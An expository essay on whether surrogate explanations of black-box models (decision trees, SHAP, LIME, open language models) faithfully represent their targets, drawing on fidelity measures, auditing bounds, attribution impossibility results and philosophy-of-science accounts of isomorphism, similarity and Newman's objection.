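In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) say there should be a "formal linkage, such as isomorphism or similarity" between any explanatory model and the original. An isomorphism is a one-to-one map that preserves relations in both directions. Without a link, they hold, there is no basis for saying that the surrogate's explanation applies to the black box. They add that most surrogates now in use lack rigorous assurances. They credit the requirement to Durán, who in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021) separates the explanans, the explanandum and the relation between them, and objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations.

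It helps to write out the inference that the link is supposed to license:

- The tree has property Q.
- The tree stands in relation R to the network.
- Whenever two models stand in relation R, they share property Q.
- Therefore the network has property Q.

Which relation is good enough depends on Q. Suppose the tree and the network agree perfectly on outputs, giving the same decision for every possible applicant. That is enough if Q is "refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000", but not if Q is "checks income before debts". A second tree that checks debts before income refuses exactly the same people, so we can't infer from perfect agreement which of the two trees, if either, resembles the network.

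Mattioli and colleagues don't specify which properties the link has to preserve. They contrast surrogates with formal explanations, which come with logical guarantees about the original model. An abductive explanation, for example, is a minimal set of feature values that suffices for the predicted class. For an applicant with an income of £20,000 and debts of £15,000, the loan tree has two such explanations, since either figure alone is enough for a refusal. For suitable models, such as random forests, a program can prove such statements about the model itself, so S doesn't have to assume that they carry over from a surrogate. But the statements are still about outputs, and both loan trees have the same abductive explanations for every applicant even though they run their tests in a different order.

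### What fidelity measures

People who fit surrogates seldom try to prove an isomorphism. They usually offer fidelity. For a target f, a surrogate g and a set D of inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

fidelity(g, f; D) = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. When the outputs are numbers, a mean squared difference or a correlation takes the place of the count.

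The score depends on D, and the loan and lesion examples show how much. Suppose the bank's network refuses five applicants in every hundred. A "tree" with no tests at all, which approves everyone, has a fidelity of 95%. It is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions that people ask the bank to explain. (The F1 score that Bastani and colleagues used would expose this tree, provided one computes it for the refusals.)

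The network that relied on rulers and the tree that tested the lesion's border agreed on all 100 lesions because rulers and irregular borders always appeared together. If the clinic starts putting a ruler in a random half of its photographs, the fidelity falls to about 50%, although neither model has changed.

A larger sample would not have revealed this. If two models agree on 100 inputs drawn at random from some source, they could still disagree on up to about 3% of inputs from that source, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 agreements, this upper bound drops to about 0.03%. But it applies only to inputs from the same source, where the rulers and the borders occur together.

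High fidelity still justifies using the tree to predict what the network will do with similar inputs, which may be all a loan adviser wants. It helps much less in choosing among surrogates that fit equally well but use different tests.

### Who can check a local surrogate?

Local surrogates need a local version of the formula. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat a local explanation of a classifier f at an input x as a region R around x together with a simple classifier g. The local loss is the probability that f and g disagree on an input drawn from the data, given that it falls in the region:

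L(x) = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R].

Local fidelity is then 1 − L(x). A low loss means little unless we know the size of the region R. If R contains only x, a classifier that repeats f(x) has a loss of zero, but the user learns nothing from it. If R contains every input, a g with low loss could replace f.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much data an outsider needs to check such explanations. For example, job applicants at a company might pool their application data, the decisions they received and the accompanying explanations. They can't submit invented applications to the company's model. They also have reason to be suspicious, because a provider that controls both the model and the explainer can manipulate explanations to look favourable. For each explanation, the group can look for other applicants who fall in its region and count how often g fails to predict the decisions they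 received.

This works only if enough applicants fall in each region. Let λ be the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ. With too few cases, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some classifier and some explainer, even if every explanation consists of a box-shaped region and a constant label, as anchors do. In the other direction, they give a method that succeeds with about

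1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here γ is the local loss above which an explanation counts as bad, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the precision of the audit. If the smallest region holds 1% of the data, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term already comes to a million.

With many features, λ can be far smaller than 1%. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere uses a ball-shaped region and a linear classifier, then either its local loss is at least 1/6 or its region holds at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which for 20 features is less than one case in a billion. A ball large enough to contain other data includes too much of the sphere's curve for a linear classifier to fit.

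The spheres are artificial, and the lower bound describes the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be both useful and auditable for tabular data with few features, and SHAP falls outside their results because it specifies neither a region nor a local classifier. The bound also assumes that outsiders can't choose which cases they see. Someone who can query the model freely can generate applicants in the right region instead of waiting for real ones, although they still need a way to make those applicants realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the local loss is low, which in their view is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

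### Comparing the models' reasons

If two models can give the same label for different reasons, one might try comparing the reasons. Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, proposed a measure called ShapGAP that does this with SHAP values. For each input xᵢ, one computes a list of SHAP values for the target, S_f(xᵢ), and another for the surrogate, S_g(xᵢ), and then averages the distance between them:

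ShapGAP = (1/n) Σ d(S_f(xᵢ), S_g(xᵢ)).

The distance d can be Euclidean or cosine. Cosine distance depends only on the signs and relative sizes of the values, not on their overall scale.

Mariotti and colleagues tested ShapGAP on 569 breast cancer cases with 30 features and 1,000 German credit applications with 20. They fitted two kinds of surrogate to a random forest's predictions: a logistic regression, and decision trees with a maximum depth of three, four or five and various degrees of pruning. They averaged the results over ten different splits of the data. On both datasets, the logistic regression agreed with the forest's labels more often than the trees did, but its SHAP values were much further from the forest's. Someone who selected a surrogate by fidelity would therefore choose the regression, even though a tree would score better on ShapGAP.

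This was a useful warning, but it rests on only two datasets and one kind of target. A forest is a collection of trees, so it is not very surprising that single trees resemble it more closely than a linear model does. Mariotti and colleagues also used different algorithms to compute SHAP values for trees and for linear models, which may explain some of the gap.

There is a more basic question about what ShapGAP adds to fidelity. Go back to the ruler-reliant network and the border-testing tree, and suppose that half the photographs show both a ruler and an irregular border while the other half show neither. Both models output 1 for "melanoma" and 0 otherwise, so the average output is 0.5. For a photograph that shows both, the SHAP values depend on how one fills in an absent feature:

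| Filling in an absent feature | Network (ruler, border) | Tree (ruler, border) | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the other feature | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.71 |
| As expected given the other feature | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |

In the first row, ShapGAP detects the difference because independent filling creates images with a ruler and a regular border, or with no ruler and an irregular border, and the two models disagree on these. In the second row, the filled-in images all resemble the data, where the models agree perfectly, so ShapGAP finds no difference. ShapGAP therefore detects the unfaithful tree only when it runs both models on inputs that the fidelity test left out. An ordinary fidelity test on those inputs would also have detected it.

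Mariotti and colleagues describe ShapGAP as a comparison of "reasoning paths", with SHAP as a proxy. This overstates what ShapGAP compares if a path includes the steps by which a model reaches its output. The two loan trees, one testing income first and the other debts, give the same output for every input, so their exact SHAP values are the same for any given background. In Räz's notation, SHAP values depend on the function F and the data, not on how the model M computes F.

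SHAP values may be an unreliable measure even for F. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that the values are approximations in practice. According to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, even exact scores mislead people about which features have more influence for some models.

### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose S gives up on internal workings and only wants to know how the network behaves near one input. Would raising this applicant's income raise the score? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values and Integrated Gradients can fail to answer even this. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

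- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

A case with one feature shows the difficulty. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. Here are three models:

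- f₁(x) = x.
- f₂ rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling.
- f₃ rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1.

All three functions have an attribution of 1. If the user raises x slightly above 1, the output of f₁ rises, the output of f₂ falls, and the output of f₃ doesn't change. A positive attribution is therefore compatible with any of these three results.

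The general theorem extends this to many features. Given any behaviour for one feature near x and any number as its attribution, a rich enough class of models contains a model with both. So no rule for guessing the local behaviour from the attribution alone can do better than random guessing on every model. Formally, the rule's specificity (how reliably it accepts a true hypothesis about the model) is at most one minus its sensitivity (how reliably it rejects a false one), and a rule that ignores the model can reach the same bound.

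The assumptions are mild. Some of the baseline has to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class has to include simple piecewise linear functions, which networks of moderate size can represent. Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem guaranteed only that a surrogate fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a very large one, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues locate the failure right around the input the user asked about.

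The theorem concerns the worst case, and real networks might be better behaved than f₂. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they asked whether raising a feature would raise the output on average, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than chance on the images. These tests used individual pixels as features, which are harder to assess than the larger patches LIME normally uses for images.

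The theorem does not apply to a user who knows that the model is linear, or to one who asks only about extremely small changes and looks at the gradient. Everyone else can query the model. Suppose S wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random queries will detect such sensitivity about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features at once, they estimate that a detection rate of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. That is a lot of queries, but this method needs no surrogate, and its conclusion is directly about the target.

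The result also complicates the use of ShapGAP. At a given input, f₁ and f₂ have identical attributions but opposite local behaviour. Two models can also behave identically near x but have different SHAP values there because they differ far from x. The size of the gap at one input therefore doesn't show whether the models respond alike there.

### Language models that agree on the answer

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models with matching outputs also have matching reasons for them. The surrogate here is an open model, such as Llama or Qwen, whose internal states researchers can examine. They would like to apply what they learn from it to a closed model such as GPT-4o, which they can reach only through an interface that returns its outputs. Unlike LIME's surrogates or a distilled tree, the open model has not been fitted to the outputs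 of the model it stands in for, and it need not be simple.

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each prompt they recorded the log-odds, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and took the resulting shift in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. For five open models they also recorded how the deletion changed the internal state at the last layer, and how much attention weight each part of the prompt received. Language models use attention weights to combine information from different words. They also repeated the test by deleting single words instead of sentences.

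The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models, measured by r², the share of variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for.

| What is compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Size of the change in internal state (open models) | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Direction of that change relative to the yes/no axis (open models) | 0.201 | 0.019 |
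| Average attention (open models) | 0.904 | 0.801 |

In the sentence test, every pair of models agreed less on attributions than on log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues tried seven settings in all, including other benchmarks, and the same was true of 360 of the 385 comparisons across these settings. They say that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why.

Their own checks weaken the summary somewhat. The log-odds form two clusters, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for those whose answer is no, and any two competent models will share these clusters. Within the "yes" questions, agreement on log-odds falls to 0.498 and agreement on attributions is 0.428. Within the "no" questions the figures are 0.407 and 0.429, so the gap between the two measures disappears. Among questions that both models answer correctly, attributions agree more than log-odds, at 0.559 against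 0.214 for "yes" and 0.508 against 0.197 for "no". This last comparison is hard to interpret, because selecting correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower r². Still, much of the overall log-odds agreement of 0.718 seems to reflect both models answering correctly. That is a reason to distrust the high score for predictions, but it doesn't change the modest score for attributions.

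A surrogate with modest average accuracy can still work well on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence in each passage that most affected GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right one 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for counting shared words. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not help identify the prompts where it could serve as a guide.

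The closed models in the study are no longer the leading ones. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because the method needs log-probabilities, which these models don't give users. The study also covers only multiple-choice tasks. Deleting a sentence can leave a prompt unlike anything in normal use.

The rows for internal states bear most directly on the demand for a formal link, because they show two models resembling each other inside and still differing in what their answers depend on. The shift in log-odds after a deletion is a product of three factors:

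shift = (size of the internal change) × (length of the yes/no axis) × (cosine of the angle between the change and the axis).

The axis is a fixed direction in the model's internal space, and moving along it makes "yes" more likely. A deletion can change two models' internal states by similar amounts but push one towards "yes" and leave the other's answer unchanged, because the changes point in different directions relative to the axis. The pairs of open models agree well on the size of the change but poorly on its direction. Attention is an even worse guide. Average attention is nearly the same across the open models, but a surrogate's average attention accounts for a median of only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. A researcher who knew that two of these models attend to the same words would still have almost no idea which sentences either model's answer depends on.

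## What would isomorphism or similarity between surrogate and network require?

Mattioli and colleagues suggest two formal links, isomorphism and similarity. Philosophers of science have long debated both as accounts of how scientific models represent the world. Both definitions leave much for someone to decide before the relation can hold or fail.

### Structures and maps

XOR is a useful test case again, this time with a network whose inner workings are small enough to write down. It has two hidden units:

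- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. When each input is 0 or 1, the hidden state (h₁, h₂) can only be (0,0), (1,0) or (2,1).

In logic, a structure is a set of objects, called its domain, together with relations on that set: ⟨A, R₁, …, Rₙ⟩. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains, it doesn't matter what the objects are, and a relation is only a list of the objects, or groups of objects, that stand in it. One structure for the XOR network has the three hidden states as its objects and two relations:

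- *Yes* holds of a state that leads to output 1. Only (1,0) does.
- *Next* holds between two states if switching one input from 0 to 1 takes the network from one to the other. It leads from (0,0) to (1,0) and from (1,0) to (2,1).

A surrogate might count the ones in the input and output 1 if the count is exactly one. Its objects are the counts 0, 1 and 2. *Yes* holds of 1, and *Next* leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

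An *isomorphism* is a function f that pairs the objects of A with those of B one to one, leaving none over on either side, such that for every relation R and all objects a₁ to aₖ

Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇔ Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₖ)).

The function that sends (0,0) to 0, (1,0) to 1 and (2,1) to 2 meets this condition, so the counter is isomorphic to the structure we chose for the network.

A *homomorphism* only has to preserve relations in one direction, and it may send several objects to one:

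Rᴬ(a₁, …, aₖ) ⇒ Rᴮ(f(a₁), …, f(aₖ)).

For example, a simpler surrogate might track only whether the number of ones is even or odd, and output 1 for odd. Its *Next* leads from even to odd and from odd to even. Sending (0,0) and (2,1) to "even" and (1,0) to "odd" preserves both relations. The reverse fails because in the surrogate a second one leads back to the starting state, while the network moves on to (2,1).

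Andreas Bartels, who defends homomorphism as an account of scientific models, adds two conditions: every object in B must have a counterpart in A, and any relation between objects in B must also hold between all the corresponding objects in A. Pero and Suárez point out in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism* that this is stronger than the standard notion. The even/odd surrogate fails the second condition but meets a weaker version that Bartels also considers, in which the relation need only hold between some of the corresponding objects in A.

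*Partial isomorphism* allows for ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* illustrates it with the billiard-ball model of a gas. The balls' velocities correspond to those of the atoms, their colours correspond to nothing, and for some of their other properties nobody yet knows. Each relation therefore has three parts: R₊ lists the cases where it holds, R₋ the cases where it does not, and R₀ the undetermined ones. A partial isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing f such that, for any group of objects a,

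R₊ᴬ(a) ⇔ R₊ᴮ(f(a)) and R₋ᴬ(a) ⇔ R₋ᴮ(f(a)).

If R₀ is empty, a partial isomorphism is an ordinary isomorphism. Suppose an analyst has identified the network's hidden states but hasn't tested how they follow one another. All of *Next* then belongs in R₀, and a partial isomorphism with the counter gives the analyst no information about *Next*.

### What a match licenses

In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, Swoyer (1991) argues that when a representation and its subject share a structure, people can draw conclusions about the subject by reasoning about the representation. If the counter and the network's hidden states are isomorphic, anything true of the counter that we can state using only *Yes* and *Next* is also true of the hidden states. This supplies the missing premise, that models standing in the right relation share property Q, but only if Q can be stated in those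 terms. "Checks income before debts" carries over from the loan tree to the bank's network only if "before" is one of the relations the map preserves.

A homomorphism from network to surrogate supports fewer inferences. It guarantees that relations in the network reappear in the surrogate, so we can infer only that a relation missing from the surrogate is also missing from the network. For example, the even/odd surrogate has no step from even to even, so we can infer that the network has no single step between (0,0) and (2,1). But we can't infer from the surrogate's step back to its starting state that the network also steps back to its own.

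These inferences also require specifying which part of one model stands for which part of the other. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science, calls this an "assignment". Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that scientists who use generic neural networks to study the world usually make no such assignment. They infer something about the world from the result of the model's calculations. Kieval is writing about what networks represent, but the same step is missing when someone uses a test in a loan tree to make a claim about the network's internal steps without pairing the test with any internal state.

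### Matching a coarser version

The counter is not isomorphic to the whole network, because the structure we chose leaves out the weights, the two units as separate objects, and every state the network would reach on inputs other than 0 and 1.

Isomorphic structures have the same number of objects, but a surrogate simple enough for a person to understand has far fewer than a large network. A decision tree of depth three has at most 15 nodes, whereas a layer of 100 units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states. Such a surrogate can therefore match only a coarser version of the network, one that treats enormous numbers of states as the same. Someone has to decide which states to group together and which relations to keep.

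Pero and Suárez, following Bas van Fraassen, make the same point about scientific models in general. Anyone claiming an isomorphism must first choose a domain and a set of relations to describe the target. Physical targets are harder still, because a gas, for example, is not a set with relations on it, and it is unclear what being isomorphic to a gas could mean. A trained network mostly avoids this difficulty because it is already a mathematical object, but its weights don't determine which structure to use. The objects in the domain could be single units, whole layers, or directions in the space of internal states, and the more freely people can choose, the easier it is to find a match.

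Pero and Suárez also distinguish two ways a model can be wrong about its target. It *abstracts* when a relation holds in the target but not between the corresponding objects in the model:

Rᴬ(a) and not Rᴮ(f(a)).

It *pretends* when the reverse is true:

Rᴮ(f(a)) and not Rᴬ(a).

The even/odd surrogate falsely represents a second 1 as returning the network to where it started. Requiring a homomorphism rules out abstraction but permits this kind of pretence. A surrogate's builder can also avoid the charge of abstraction by leaving an awkward relation off the list of relations to be preserved, so a homomorphism is informative only to someone who has seen the list.

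### A tree with the right outputs and no match

Suppose someone fits a decision tree to the two-unit network, and the tree tests x₁ and then x₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Network's hidden state | Tree after first test | Tree after second test | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1 |
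| (1,1) | (2,1) | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0 |

The tree agrees with the network on every input, but no function takes the network's hidden states to the tree's states. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both put the network in the hidden state (1,0), but they put the tree in different states, "x₁ = 0" and "x₁ = 1". The same problem arises for the tree's states after the second test, and for a tree that tests x₂ first. In general, a map from network to tree exists only if any two inputs that put the network in the same state also put the tree in the same state. Perfect agreement on outputs doesn't guarantee this, so it is weaker than a structural match.

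There is a function in the opposite direction, from the tree's end points to the network's hidden states, because each of the four end points corresponds to one input and the input determines the hidden state. But such a function exists for any network given the same inputs, so it is no evidence about this network in particular.

The input layer is also part of the network and contains x₁, so a defender of the tree could map that layer to the result of the first test. This match would show only that the network receives x₁.

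Another network for XOR matches the tree more closely. It has three hidden units, a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂) and c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs a + b − 2c. The value of a gives the result of the tree's first test, and a and b together give the end point, so hidden states can be mapped to tree states. Whether this is a structural match depends on which relations the structure includes. If it includes the order of the tests, the match fails again, because the tree tests x₁ before x₂ while the network computes a and b in the same layer.

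Both networks give the same outputs on the four inputs, so someone who can only query them can't tell them apart. The tree's first test corresponds to a hidden state in only one of them. The counter matches the two-unit network exactly and is at least as easy to understand as the tree, but a procedure that only fits trees can't find it.

### Similarity as shared features

Similarity seems less demanding than isomorphism, because two models can be somewhat similar without an exact map between them. Without further conditions, it demands almost nothing, since any two things share some property. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore held that anyone claiming similarity has to specify its respects and degrees. In one of his examples, the earth and moon are similar to a Newtonian model of two particles in their positions and velocities (the respects), which are very close to those in the model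 (the degree).

Weisberg turned this idea into a score. One lists the features of a model and its target, separating attributes from mechanisms, and gives each a weight that reflects its importance. In simplified form,

similarity = shared / (shared + model only + target only),

where each term is the total weight of the features in that group.

Suppose we compare the XOR tree and the two-unit network, counting their outputs for the four inputs as attributes, and the network's three calculations and the tree's three tests (one of x₁ and one of x₂ on each branch) as mechanisms. They share all four attributes and no mechanisms. Their similarity is 1 if mechanisms have no weight, 4/(4 + 3 + 3) = 0.4 if every feature has the same weight, and 0 if only mechanisms count. A loan adviser who wants to predict decisions has a reason to give mechanisms no weight, while someone who wants to know how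 the network reaches them has a reason to count only mechanisms. The score is useful for stating their disagreement, but it doesn't determine which weights either of them should use.

Wendy Parker has objected that counting shared features handles near misses badly. If the loan tree refuses applicants below £30,000 and the network's decision changes at £30,400, the two do not strictly share a threshold. Someone has to decide whether thresholds £400 apart count as the same feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Donal Khosrowi has suggested that "sharing a feature" should sometimes mean having exactly the same feature and sometimes one that is close enough.

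### Similarity as distance, for an observer

Similarity can also be defined solely by distance, meaning the average difference between the target's outputs and the surrogate's. For labels, this distance is one minus fidelity. The tree, the counter and the even/odd surrogate are all at distance zero from the XOR network.

Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, build a more general theory on this measure. In their account, B explains A for an observer who finds B close to A and less complex than A. An observer consists of a set of permitted translations between kinds of data and a complexity score for each building block of a model. Translations make it possible to compare models with different inputs and outputs:

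(1/n) Σ d(m(g(l(xᵢ))), f(xᵢ)).

Here f is the target, g is the surrogate and d is the difference between two outputs. The translation l turns an input for the target into an input for the surrogate, and m turns the surrogate's output back into the target's format. The surrogate's distance from the target is the smallest value that the permitted translations allow (strictly, the greatest lower bound). In the skin-lesion example, l was the encoder that turned a photograph into 256 numbers. If the observer only permits leaving the data unchanged, the result is ordinary fidelity.

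Colombini and colleagues require that translations never increase the distance between two pieces of data, but this is a weak safeguard. If we measure the distance between two XOR inputs by the number of digits that differ, XOR never increases it. The definitions therefore let an observer permit XOR as the translation l, though no sensible observer would. With this translation, a surrogate that copies its input to its output is at distance zero from the network. It also has zero complexity, because the translation computes XOR and only the surrogate's building blocks count.

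Complexity, unlike distance, depends on the algorithm. Colombini and colleagues give the example of sorting a list, where complexity should depend on the sorting procedure and not on the function alone. They calculate a model's complexity by adding up the scores an observer gives to its blocks. If an observer scores every non-linear operation at 1, the XOR network has complexity 2 and the tree, with three tests, has complexity 3, so the tree does not explain the network. If an observer scores a yes-or-no test at 1 and a ReLU at 5, the tree has complexity 3 and the network 10, so the tree does explain the network. Neither observer compares the tree's blocks with the network's, so a tree can explain a network in this sense without matching its structure.

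The experiments used MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network as the target. One surrogate scores how strongly each of 170 small patches cut from training images appears anywhere in the picture, then weights the scores. Another surrogate applies a single layer of weights directly to the pixels.

| Model | Parameters | Non-linear operations | Agreement with target |
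|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | 228,010 | 37,578 | – |
| Patch surrogate | 1,710 | 180 | 92.4% |
| Single-layer surrogate | 7,850 | 10 | 90.9% |

The patch surrogate is simpler if we count parameters, but the single layer is simpler if we count non-linear operations. The agreement figures are weak evidence of how well either surrogate captures the target, because Colombini and colleagues trained all the models on the correct labels, not on the target's outputs, and much of the agreement arises because the models are usually right. The agreement figure for the patch surrogate is also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracies of 95.3% for the surrogate and 97.8% for the target. If both accuracies were measured on the same images, the two models must agree on at least 93.1% of them.

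The framework has one more ingredient, symmetry. A model is *equivariant* if transforming its input changes its output in a matching way. For a classifier, this usually means that the label stays the same: a 7 shifted to the left is still a 7. Colombini and colleagues prove that a surrogate without the target's symmetry must lose some fidelity. Let G be a group of transformations that never change the target's label, and let NE be the set of pairs of a transformation and an input for which the surrogate's label does change. The surrogate then disagrees with the target on at least

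|NE| / (2|G|)

inputs. The reason is that the surrogate gives two labels where the target gives one, so at least one of the surrogate's labels must differ from the target's.

Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the XOR network's output. A surrogate that outputs x₁ changes its answer when we swap the digits of (0,1) or (1,0), so NE has two members. G also has two (swapping, and leaving the input alone), and the bound is 1/2, so the surrogate and the network must disagree on at least one input. They disagree on two. The four-leaf tree passes this test because swapping doesn't change its output. Swapping does change its path, since (0,1) and (1,0) take different branches, while the network's hidden state stays the same. So no map from the network to the tree exists, and a bound on outputs cannot detect this.

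### Suárez's objections

A surrogate is supposed to explain the network and not the reverse, but isomorphism holds in both directions. This is one of several reasons why Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, rejects theories that reduce representation to isomorphism or similarity. Poznic (2016), in *Representation and Similarity*, reconstructs the argument using one of Suárez's examples, Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X. The portrait represents the Pope, but it doesn't represent itself, and the Pope doesn't represent the portrait. Francis Bacon's variation on the portrait represents the portrait but not the Pope. So representation is not reflexive, symmetric or transitive. Isomorphism is all three, and similarity, as usually understood, is reflexive and symmetric.

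One reply is to use a relation that has a direction. There is a homomorphism from the XOR network's structure to the even/odd surrogate's, but none in the other direction. Similarity can have a direction too. In psychological studies, people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Colombini and colleagues' distance also depends on which model is the target. This solves the problem of symmetry but not of reflexivity, since every model is at distance zero from itself. Their formal definition makes every network an explanation of itself, because it only requires the surrogate to be no more complex than the target. Their informal definition avoids this by requiring the surrogate to be less complex.

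In Giere's later work, the direction of representation comes from the people who use the model. A scientist uses a model to represent a target by proposing, for some purpose, that the two are similar in certain respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the scientist's intention alone then makes the model a representation, and similarity only determines whether it is accurate. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, argues that accounts based on relations such as similarity only appear to conflict with accounts based on use, and Poznic likewise thinks the two can complement each other.

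Poznic also points out that the argument from logic shows only that similarity is not *sufficient* for representation. A relation that is not symmetric can still have a symmetric necessary condition. Parenthood, for example, is not symmetric, but it requires parent and child to belong to the same species, which is a symmetric relation. Ghins, in *The structural view of representation*, similarly holds that an isomorphism or homomorphism is necessary but not sufficient for a representation to succeed. Otávio Bueno and Steven French argue that the success of scientific models would be a miracle without any similarity or partial isomorphism. They also doubt that paintings are a good guide to science.

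Suárez also disputes the necessity claim. His example is Newtonian mechanics without relativistic corrections, which represents the solar system although its predictions are slightly wrong. He says the size of the gap between predicted and observed values is what matters, and a claim of similarity alone doesn't specify it. Poznic answers that similarity comes in degrees and that an inexact description can be accurate enough for a purpose. For surrogates, the distance between the surrogate's outputs and the network's can measure the degree of similarity, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

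Pero and Suárez argue that even homomorphism is too strict to define representation, because most scientific models abstract away features of their targets. A loan tree that ignores postcodes still represents a network that relies on them, though poorly. This objection matters less for surrogates than it might seem, because we already know which network the loan tree represents. Someone chose that network and fitted the tree to its decisions. We still need to know whether the tree describes the network correctly, and Pero and Suárez accept that structural maps can help to assess the accuracy of mathematical models.

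## Why is a bare structural match so easy to obtain?

The counter matched the two-unit XOR network only after we had chosen the three hidden states as the objects, and *Yes* and *Next* as the relations. A weaker claim, without those choices, is that the network contains *some* objects and *some* relations that match the surrogate's. Philosophers have several arguments, known as triviality arguments, that claims of this kind are true of almost anything and therefore give very little information. An early one concerned our knowledge of the physical world.

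### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. When we hear two notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes differ in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is. The mathematician Max Newman objected that this leaves us with almost no knowledge of it.

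Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, uses "the same structure" to mean isomorphism. In his example, a group of people has the same structure as a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

The trouble is that we can also start with a structure and impose it on other objects. Take a set A with a relation R, and any set B with the same number of members. Pair the members one to one with a function f, and define a relation S on B by

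S(f(a₁), f(a₂)) ⇔ R(a₁, a₂).

B now has the structure of A, because we defined S so that it would. We used no fact about B except its size.

A two-place relation is a list of ordered pairs. Four objects form 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, and each is either on the list or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. If we treat isomorphic relations as the same, 3,044 different structures remain. For any four things, whether hidden states or planets, there is a relation among them with each of these structures. Someone who says "some relation among these things has structure W" has therefore told us only that there are four of them, or at least four if the relation may leave some out.

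A bare structural match is easy to obtain because any list of pairs counts as a relation under Russell's own definition. Newman argues that it would not help to count only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. He gives an example with four events named a, α, β and γ. Suppose the structure we want joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. The relation "one is a, and the other is α, β or γ" is fictitious. But "their names come from different alphabets" joins exactly the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Newman thinks a similar relation can always be found, because anyone who knows one structure of the events can use it to name them.

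Russell's defender then has to say that the relation must be *important*. Newman sees no way to judge this if all we know about the relations is which pairs they join. He concludes that Russell must accept that we directly know at least one relation between unperceived events, which he calls "causal proximity". A claim about the structure that this relation produces would be substantial. But Russell would lose the neat division he wanted between structure, which we can know, and everything else, because once we know one thing about the world that isn't structural, it is hard to say why we couldn't know others.

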